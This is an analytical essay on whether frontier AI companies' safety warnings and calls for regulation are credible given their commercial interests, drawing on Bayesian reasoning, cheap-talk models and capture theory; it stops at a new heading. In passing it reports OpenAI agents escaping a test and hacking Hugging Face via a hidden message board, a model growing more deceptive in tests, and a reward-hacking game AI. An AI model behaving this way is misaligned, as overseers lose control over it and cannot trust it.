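# How AI companies' safety statements are read as commercial interest, and what joining safety coalitions does to their credibility

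## AI companies' safety statements and the audiences that judge them

Frontier companies, which train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time, issue some of the starkest public warnings about what such models could do. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all spoken of grave risks from the technology they sell. Safety advocacy here means public statements in which an AI company warns of AI's dangers, asks for rules or promises caution. Critics often see it as salesmanship or lobbying, while defenders see it as sincere concern.

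In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, registered to sell shares on the stock market. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it was expected to be worth more than $1 trillion. Why would a seller describe its own product this way, and why would anyone who believed the description keep selling it?

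AI companies list these risks partly because companies that go public have to disclose whatever might hurt their shareholders. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list is long even by that standard. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while the list in rival SpaceX's filing fills 38 of more than 250. Anthropic's founders told shareholders why they sell AI despite the risks, writing that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

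### From the extinction statement to the autumn of 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, and Meta's leaders did not. Many of the other signers ran no AI company, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Someone who distrusted Altman's motives might have less reason to suspect a climate scientist of commercial interest. However, the statement names no law and contains no promise, so it commits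 its signers to nothing.

Leading developers gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic backed transparency laws in California and New York. Statements came much faster in 2026. Before the summer Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the cyberattacks it might enable. In June Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety, OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, and Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially to go public. In July OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Late that month more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies petitioned the US government to help slow automated AI development. In early September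 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei called for pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to AFP's report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). At the end of the month OpenAI scrapped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had grown more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's share filing followed in October. In November Amodei outlined a law for frontier companies, and OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models.

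### Four kinds of statement

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a warning is a claim about the world that can be tested over time, and this one has a near date. But Amodei claimed only that the agents could have this capability, so a year without a takeover would not refute him.

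An AI company that requests regulation is asking a government to bind it along with everyone else. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Legislators can judge such a proposal on its merits, regardless of who made it, because it is a policy recommendation rather than a factual claim.

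Some safety statements are promises about a company's own conduct. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI stated that it was pacing its models, which included pausing internal training or holding a model back when it needed more time to meet "our safety standards". It could cite an example, since it had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI sets those standards and decides when it has met them, with review by its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, so an outsider would have trouble telling what counted as a breach.

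A collective commitment is a safety promise that several companies make together, with or without a government. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to have internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees them all. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so observers could also draw conclusions from who did not sign.

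Real documents mix different kinds of statements. Amodei's September essay contains the botnet warning, a promise that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access, and a call for governments to make other companies do the same. Readers who ask whether the essay is believable have to judge each of these separately, and may reach different answers.

### Who is listening, and what they have to decide

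Legislators must decide whether to pass a law and how much of a company's proposal to put into it. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026) went through the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology. That seems the right method for Congress, which needs to know what each clause would do. Altman's motives matter mainly where members and their staff cannot work out the effects.

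Voters seldom read provisions. They have to decide whether AI safety should affect their vote at all, and whether they can accept companies regulating themselves, the arrangement Trump told reporters he favoured.

Customers have a more practical concern, which is whether a product is safe to build a business on. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, noted that Anthropic's attention to safety had helped it win large companies as clients, because many of the measures it took to prevent catastrophe also made its models more reliable and easier to control. Corporate buyers can therefore reward safety work even if they have no view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

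A promise of restraint can make a company's shares worth more or less to investors, because it may lower the chance of a ruinous accident but may also slow growth. In *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, The Business Times asked how shareholders eager for profits would react to a slowdown. Investors also have to consider risks from other companies. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, Mint reported.

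AI companies compete hard for job candidates, who are choosing where to spend years of their lives. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asked them to tell this to the companies they had turned down, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account, and it flatters him. Coxon's career fits the first part of the account but also shows its limits. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, and within the year he quit and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

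A competitor has to decide whether to match a promise, ignore it, or fight the rule a rival has asked for. Altman matched Amodei's promise on embedded evaluators almost at once. Smaller companies are in a different position, because they may have to follow arrangements they had little part in making. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that they were displeased, the same week the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to discuss oversight of frontier models.

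Independent safety researchers are the audience best able to check a company's safety statements for themselves, if the company gives them access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that test AI models or study their inner workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the agreements cover access to unreleased models, training data and source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. Such groups must judge whether the access is enough for them to vouch for anything, knowing that legislators and investors may rely on their verdict.

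The consequences of misjudging a warning also vary among these listeners, so two people who think it equally likely to be true can reasonably act differently. A customer who wrongly dismisses a warning about runaway AI may lose very little personally. A legislator who does the same leaves a whole country exposed, and one who wrongly accepts such a warning burdens an industry needlessly.

### Truth, sincerity, interest and credibility

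Disputes over AI companies' safety statements tend to conflate four questions: whether the statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether it should change a listener's mind. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, a sincere speaker can be wrong about a danger, and a cynical one can describe a real danger accurately because doing so is good for business.

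An exchange in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* shows how easily people shift between asking whether a safety statement is true and asking whether it serves the company's interest. Critics in Silicon Valley said that Amodei was exaggerating AI's risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. Amodei replied that his concerns were genuine, that people could already verify some of what he said, and that the rest would depend on the future. The critics had claimed both that the risks are smaller than he says and that his warnings serve Anthropic's interest. His assurance that he was sincere answers neither claim. His point about verification is a much better reply because it bears on whether the warnings are true.

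Kahn read Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a marketing message as much as a prophecy, because its remedies match the way Anthropic already presents itself to buyers. He added that this did not make Amodei insincere.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine, but did not think Anthropic should set the pace, because it was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. This objection is about power, so even someone who fully believed a company's warning could oppose putting that company in charge of the remedy.

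### How much a warning should move a listener

Credibility has two senses: how far a statement does change a listener's belief, and how far it should. Polls and experiments can measure what listeners do. For what they should do there is a standard piece of arithmetic, Bayes's rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. The listener starts with some odds that a hypothesis is true, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With P for probability and an upright bar for "given", the rule for a company that has just issued a warning is:

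P(sincere | warning) / P(insincere | warning) = [P(sincere) / P(insincere)] × [P(warning | sincere) / P(warning | insincere)]

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere. Suppose also that sincere companies issue a warning of this kind 90% of the time and insincere ones 60% of the time (both figures are invented). Out of 100 sincere and 100 insincere companies, 90 sincere and 60 insincere ones would issue the warning. Since 90 of those 150 warnings come from sincere companies, hearing one should raise the listener's belief in the company's sincerity from 50% to only 60%. Silence would change the listener's belief more. Only 10 sincere companies would stay quiet, compared with 40 insincere ones, so belief in a quiet company's sincerity should fall to 20%.

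How much a warning raises belief in a company's sincerity depends on how likely an insincere company would be to issue the same warning. If that probability were 9%, belief would rise to 91%. If it were 85%, belief would rise only slightly, to 51%. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* gave two readings of the companies' behaviour in June 2026, which differ largely over this probability. The charitable reading is that the companies believe in the risks and want guardrails that apply equally to their competitors. The other is that policy papers require no sacrifice, and the companies' real commitments lie in their product launches and share sales. A reader who takes the second view thinks an insincere company would have been almost as likely as a sincere one to publish the same papers.

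The discussion so far concerns sincerity. A listener who wants to know whether AI is dangerous needs a different ratio, the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if it is not. This ratio can be low even when the speaker is sincere. Suppose a company's founders became convinced of the danger years ago and would keep warning of it whatever their tests showed. Their warning is equally probable whether or not AI is dangerous, so the ratio is 1, and even a listener who is certain they mean it learns nothing about the danger from hearing it again. Kahn observed that Amodei had voiced the main fears of the January essay for years, and that the changes were some starker language and some shorter timelines. If anything in the essay should move a listener, it is the shorter timelines, because habit alone does not explain them, though a wish for attention might.

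## Does a commercial interest make a safety warning less believable?

People who dismiss an AI company's warning often do so because the company stands to profit from it. A December 2026 column on the conservative site Hot Air made the case bluntly: to understand what people do, first find out where their interests lie, and Amodei's lay in a kind of regulation that would suit Anthropic. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

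1. The company gains if people believe the warning.
2. A company says what it gains from saying, whether or not it is true.
3. So the warning is no evidence that the danger is real.
4. So listeners may ignore it.

Even if all four steps hold, they don't support the further conclusion some people draw, that the danger is not real. A warning that carries no information leaves listeners' beliefs unchanged, and showing that AI is safe would take evidence about AI. Judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it is the genetic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a related fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem, in which a critic rejects a position because it serves the speaker's interest. Its example is industrialists whose studies find that their own factories' pollution is within the law, and such studies may be sound even though they are self-serving.

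Critics of AI companies may not be making this mistake, though. The philosophy paper *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* argues that real accusations of bias seldom amount to "biased, therefore wrong". It describes a speaker who told an audience that people with much to lose from a change of policy backed nearly all criticism of climate predictions. When asked, the speaker agreed that he meant this as advice to scrutinise the critics' arguments. Used that way, an appeal to interest is reasonable. A speaker's interest matters most when listeners have only the speaker's word. Amodei's botnet forecast probably rests in part on what Anthropic's staff see in models that outsiders cannot use, so his interest is relevant there. It is much less relevant to a published test that other researchers can repeat.

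### Gains and losses from sounding the alarm

Amodei has tied Anthropic's commercial success to its work on safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Critics say safety warnings also benefit companies in other ways. A Hebrew commentary, Ynet's *Silicon Valley discovered that AI is dangerous. Just when its money ran out*, suggested that calling for a slowdown gives companies a convenient way to present missed targets and enormous spending to investors as caution. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI czar, wrote in September 2026 that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

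However, the benefit Amodei described comes from safety work, not from warnings, which may well frighten people off. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that misbehaving models gave ordinary investors every reason to question whether AI companies could keep growing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's share filing listed public backlash and sweeping regulation among the risks to its business. A warning could bring on both if people believed it.

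A slowdown would also be expensive for Anthropic, which plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years. Many of its costs are fixed, while its income depends largely on how much customers use its models, so it told investors that slower-than-expected growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

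Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, questioned the claim that Anthropic was using its warnings to win over the government. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March 2026, and companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. The White House also banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks in June. These setbacks are weaker evidence against a commercial motive than they seem. The White House acted because it feared that users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards, not because Anthropic had spoken out. A company may also have expected to gain from its warnings when it made them, even if it didn't.

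The first premise is therefore easier to accept for some statements than for others. A general warning does a company little harm and may attract safety-minded customers and staff, but a binding slowdown could badly hurt a company that has already committed to its data centres.

### What the company would say if there were no danger

If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the third step follows. But an interest can make a false alarm more likely without making it as likely as a true one. Suppose a listener puts the chance of a serious danger at 20%, and thinks the company would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real. The effect of the warning then depends on how often the company would warn if there were no danger (all the figures are invented):

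| Chance of a warning without danger | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (nothing to gain) | 9 | 69% |
| 60% (something to gain) | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% (would warn regardless) | 1 | 20% |

A commercial interest weakens a warning and can make it worthless as evidence, but even in the bottom row, belief in the danger stays at 20% rather than falling. For a warning to count as evidence of safety, the company would have to warn more often when there was no danger than when there was. This could happen if companies with harmless products boasted of their power while companies with dangerous ones kept quiet for fear of lawsuits. That claim would need evidence, such as companies going quiet when their tests turn out badly. OpenAI did the opposite in September, when it publicly held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results.

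Whether a self-interested warning is evidence of danger also depends on the kind of interest. A company faces large claims over cyberattacks only if its models can help someone carry them out, so a company that cared only about lawsuits would warn more when the danger was real. Its warning would be some evidence of danger, though Sacks meant his remark about liability as a criticism. A warning meant as an excuse for investors would not be evidence in this way, because a company short of money would want an excuse however safe its models were.

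In late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). A sceptic quoted by Hot Air replied that Anthropic had missed its schedule and rebranded the delay as restraint. If AI companies often miss such schedules for ordinary reasons, outsiders can learn little about danger from the announcement alone.

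Even if the ratio is 1, the fourth step does not quite follow. Listeners can disregard the company's warning, but they still have their original belief, and a 20% chance of a serious danger can be reason enough to act.

### Those who gain by denying the danger

Many people who reject the warnings have commercial interests of their own. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reports that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's September essay because a slower build-out could reduce demand for advanced chips. Since Huang's company sells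 those chips, he might well call AI safe whether or not it is.

CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reported that Brad Gerstner, who heads the investment firm Altimeter Capital, complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought were hiding a political agenda. He may be right about the agenda, but that would not make the warnings wrong, and investors can also gain or lose from what the public believes about AI. Opponents of particular rules can have a commercial interest too. Sinha wrote that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company called Trump in August and stopped a proposed self-regulator for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the three leading companies. Their objection served their own businesses, but it might still have been correct.

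Anyone who dismisses the warnings because of commercial interest has to dismiss these denials as well, which leaves them with whatever they believed at the start. But companies that train frontier models can test them before anyone else, so an honest report from them can contain more information than one from a chip designer.

### Sincere people with something to gain

Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic", but a warning can be informative without meeting that standard. A year earlier he had accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering in a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to shape the rules to serve itself. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for Anthropic's opponents. After many years of weighing what companies told him, he judged that Amodei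 and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, also thought Amodei was acting from a sense of obligation, and noted that Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces what they would keep from any commercial success, but people can want a fortune in order to give it away, and the pledge does not bind the company's other shareholders.

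Sincere people can also come to believe what suits them. Someone whose salary, shares and friendships all depend on a company has reasons to find its outlook convincing, and may adopt it without intending to deceive anyone. Their warning would be sincere, but it is no evidence of danger if they would have believed it whether or not the danger was real.

AI developers have an interest in believing that AI is very powerful but safe enough to go on building. Their beliefs would therefore probably drift toward the view that AI is dangerous in careless hands but manageable in their own. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quoted, accepted that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried. He objected that by building AI anyway, the company makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it, which he called "tractability washing". If he is right, listeners should be more suspicious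 of a company's confidence that it can manage AI than of its fears about AI.

According to The State of AI, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they were concerned about safety, and the company's reputation for safety later attracted others such as Coxon. Anthropic's later profits cannot have caused the concern its founders already had. But when a company attracts people who share a concern, their agreement is weaker evidence that the concern is justified. Suppose 1,000 researchers have looked at the same evidence and 100 of them find it alarming. If a company hires only from those 100, all of its researchers will be alarmed, but their agreement will mostly reflect how they were chosen. The same would be true of the calm researchers at a company that hired only from the other 900.

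### Warnings that seem to hurt the speaker

Some listeners trust the companies' warnings more because they run against the companies' interests. They argue that people seldom say things that damage themselves unless those things are true. Trump agreed that the companies were acting against their interests but didn't conclude that their warnings were true. On 14 September 2026 he asked on social media when, in the history of business, the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented. He had already called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and he meant the question as a criticism of the executives' business sense.

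An editor's note to Shuster (2026), in *Trump’s Easiest Layup. He May Still Miss*, took AI companies' requests for regulation seriously, arguing that people should pay attention when arsonists ask for a fire code. Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, found it odd that so many companies were begging for regulation and said it reminded him of "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

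These three reactions differ because each rests on a different guess about what the companies stand to gain or lose. Consider again the listener who starts at 20%. If a false alarm would be ruinous, a company might raise one only 5% of the time, and its warning would lift the listener's belief to 82%. If a false alarm would be profitable and the company would raise one 60% of the time, belief would rise only to 27%. So before judging the warning, the listener has to establish the company's interest from evidence other than the warning itself.

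In his question, Trump assumes that the rules would ruin the companies. They may instead expect lenient rules, or rules that hurt smaller rivals more, as the economist George Stigler's theory of regulation suggests. Altman accepted that pacing had a cost and said it would be well worth paying. But a slowdown that binds everybody could cost a company much less than slowing down alone, and could even help one that had fallen behind. Nobody can say whether a company's request goes against its interest without working out what the particular rule would do to that company.

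### How much a biased expert can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard mathematical account of advice from an interested expert. It models cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make or go back on without penalty. In the model, the expert knows something that the decision maker does not, and the two would prefer different decisions. The expert can still convey information, but only coarsely, by indicating the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the decision maker does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar.

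A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple case that fits AI regulation quite well. Let the true danger, t, lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Legislators want the strictness of their rules, y, to match the danger. The company wants somewhat stricter rules, at t + b, where b is its bias and both sides know how large it is. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the rules it gets and the rules it wants:

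legislators' loss = (y − t)²

company's loss = (y − t − b)²

A company with a bias cannot credibly report the exact danger it sees. If legislators believed whatever number they heard, a company with a bias of 0.1 that saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the rules it wanted. Legislators would expect this and stop believing the numbers.

The company can still credibly say "low" or "high". Let c be the cut-off between the two. Legislators who hear "low" choose the middle of the lower range, c/2, and those who hear "high" choose the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. The company has no reason to lie if, when the danger is exactly at the cut-off, it likes the two outcomes equally. That happens when the strictness it wants, c + b, is halfway between them:

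c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off between "low" and "high" is a danger of 0.3. Legislators respond to "low" with rules of strictness 0.15 and to "high" with rules of strictness 0.65. A company that sees a danger of 0.2 wants strictness of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". Although the legislators know the company is biased, its report cuts their average loss by 63%, from 0.083 with no report to 0.031. With a bias of 0.2, the cut-off falls to 0.1 and the reduction is only 27%. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the company can convey nothing.

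So the third step of the argument from interest, that the warning is no evidence, holds when the bias is large but not when it is small. The model also partly supports the idea of trusting statements against interest. When the company in the example says "low", it narrows the danger to less than a third of the scale, while "high" leaves more than two thirds open. The reverse would be true for someone like Huang, who gains from looser rules, so a warning from him would be more precise than a reassurance.

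Another outcome is always possible, in which legislators ignore everything the company says. The company then has no reason to choose its words carefully, so they really do mean nothing. Listeners who take the fourth step and ignore all warnings may therefore help make those warnings uninformative.

The model assumes that everyone knows the size and direction of the company's bias, but people dispute both when it comes to AI companies. It also covers only one question at a time. Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied experts who advise on several things at once, and showed that even a strongly biased expert can make believable comparisons. A company that gained equally from alarm about cyberattacks and about bioweapons would have no reason to lie about which worried it more, so its ranking of the dangers could be more credible than its overall level of alarm.

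### Experts with different interests

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all backed Amodei's call within 48 hours. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) asks what a second expert adds when both know the truth and speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision maker learns nothing beyond what the less biased one would have said alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, hearing both helps unless both are extremists. On this account, several frontier companies that all want the same thing may be no more informative than the least biased of them. Sinha dismissed the three endorsements for a simpler reason. None of them named a rate of progress, so making them required no sacrifice.

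A safety warning is more believable when an opponent agrees with it. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese government has rejected any slowdown but has also voiced concern that people could misuse AI against its critical infrastructure and political system. Because it opposes what Amodei wants, its agreement that misuse is a danger gives a listener more reason to believe the warning than Altman's does. That agreement doesn't extend to Amodei's fear of AI escaping human control.

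Real listeners may depend on opposing experts less than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2019), a second opinion did not help decision makers do better, whatever the advisers' biases, apparently because the decision makers were already good at correcting for exaggeration.

Listeners may also not know which experts are biased. *Fake Experts* (Lahr and Winkelmann, 2019) found that listeners must then balance giving enough weight to the best-informed honest experts against limiting the influence of the biased ones. A similar problem has arisen with METR, which investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Sinha, Sacks objects that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. A legislator who cannot tell whether those ties matter may discount one of the few outside groups with detailed knowledge of the attack.

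### Evidence from outside the companies

A company's commercial interest matters less when the evidence for its warning would exist whatever the company said. The July attack is partly evidence of this kind. ConsumerAffairs' *Many tech CEOs are worried about AI* reports that OpenAI gave independent researchers brief, limited access to its records, and that they determined the attack involved about 1,200 agents, which used a hidden message board although they were not supposed to communicate. That finding still depends on records OpenAI controlled. But the break-in itself happened on Hugging Face's systems, which Hugging Face can examine without anyone's permission. The break-in shows that agents can escape a test and attack outsiders, which is still well short of taking over the internet.

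Academic researchers had studied AI's capacity to break its developers' instructions and evade oversight well before the companies called for a slowdown, as Ynet's commentary acknowledged while questioning the companies' motives. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have narrowed the gap with the leading companies' private ones, and a university laboratory can test them without help from Anthropic or OpenAI. If such a model deceives its testers, Anthropic's commercial interest does not affect that result. If careful tests keep finding nothing, that should lower listeners' fears, even if Anthropic continues to warn of danger. These tests do not cover models that the companies have not released, so listeners must still rely on the companies' word about those models or on the access the companies choose to give.

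## Calls for regulation read as a way to burden competitors

A company can believe AI is dangerous and still prefer the rules that hurt its competitors most. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of something like this since May 2025, when he was President Trump's AI czar. On the podcast All-In, he called job losses and loss of control over AI legitimate worries, but said nothing justified so much alarm and there was an agenda behind it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of his campaign, traces his accusations up to December 2026, by which time he thought the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious".

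Economists had worked out the main versions of this charge decades earlier. Critics of AI companies often treat these versions as one argument, but the versions differ on who gains from a rule and how, so evidence against one may not count against another.

### Three economic theories of regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit. Cash from the government would attract new firms wanting a share, so established firms often prefer that the government keep new competitors out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase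 in his article.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways made long hauls and had less to fear from trucks, and where roads were better. The farm and railway results fit a contest between interest groups. But officials who only wanted to protect the highways would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. A retrospective in ProMarket criticised Stigler for overclaiming when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

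Stigler also thought that politics would favour small firms more than the market does. When the US limited oil imports, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest got only 3.8%. So a law that exempts startups is consistent with Stigler's theory, though the exemption limits what big companies can gain from the law.

As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle reviewed costly regulations. He expected businesses to want them gone, but found that some feared he would succeed in removing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained their fear by arguing that one rule can have both moral and commercial backers. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, while bootleggers support them because they sell alcohol illegally and want the legal sellers shut.

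In AI, the Baptists would be the researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be companies that expect a rule to hurt their competitors. Anthropic may be both, so proof that Amodei is sincere would not rule out a commercial motive at the company.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a dominant firm with many small competitors. If something raises every firm's costs, the dominant firm still gains as long as the market price rises by more than its own average cost. This requires neither a captured regulator nor a moral campaign. In a hypothetical case, a new rule costs the dominant firm $1 per unit and its competitors $5. If the competitors cut back and the price rises by $2, the dominant firm earns an extra $1 on every unit it sells. If customers won't pay more, the price doesn't rise and the dominant firm earns $1 less per unit. It benefits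 most from a mandatory standard that it can meet at almost no cost and its competitors cannot.

Honest officials writing a good rule could produce the same result. The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar point when he reassessed Stigler, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug companies in the US must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which may well benefit the public, but large companies can bear the cost far more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but they also led many smaller banks to close or sell. So an AI law that burdened small companies might still be worth having, and its backers might not have intended that burden.

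### The dispute of October 2025

On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and finds, when the light goes on, that they are real creatures. He pointed to Anthropic's newest model, which sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He also recalled an AI that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. In a boat-racing game, it drove in circles to keep collecting points, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

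Clark's policy requests were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public more, and the public to force them to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned AI systems. But he also said that a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to use such a crisis.

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported. He also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The accusation was really about Anthropic's lobbying, above all on California's SB 53, since nothing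 in Clark's speech would have cost a startup much. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 about two weeks earlier. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly.

Clark called the attack perplexing. He said that Anthropic would have preferred a federal law and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. On 21 October Amodei replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers. The exemption answers Sacks's complaint well.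 The argument about customers is weaker, because startups that train their own models compete with Anthropic, and it could gain from losing a few of them while keeping its customers.

Other people took sides, often with money at stake. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his investment firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he may gain if startups face fewer rules. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to impose AI laws on the whole country.

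Albergotti wrote in Semafor that he thought Clark and Amodei were sincere, and he attributed the dispute with Sacks to different expectations about the technology. Sacks expected gradual improvement in a competitive market, while Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself and advance faster.

### What a compliance cost does to large and small companies

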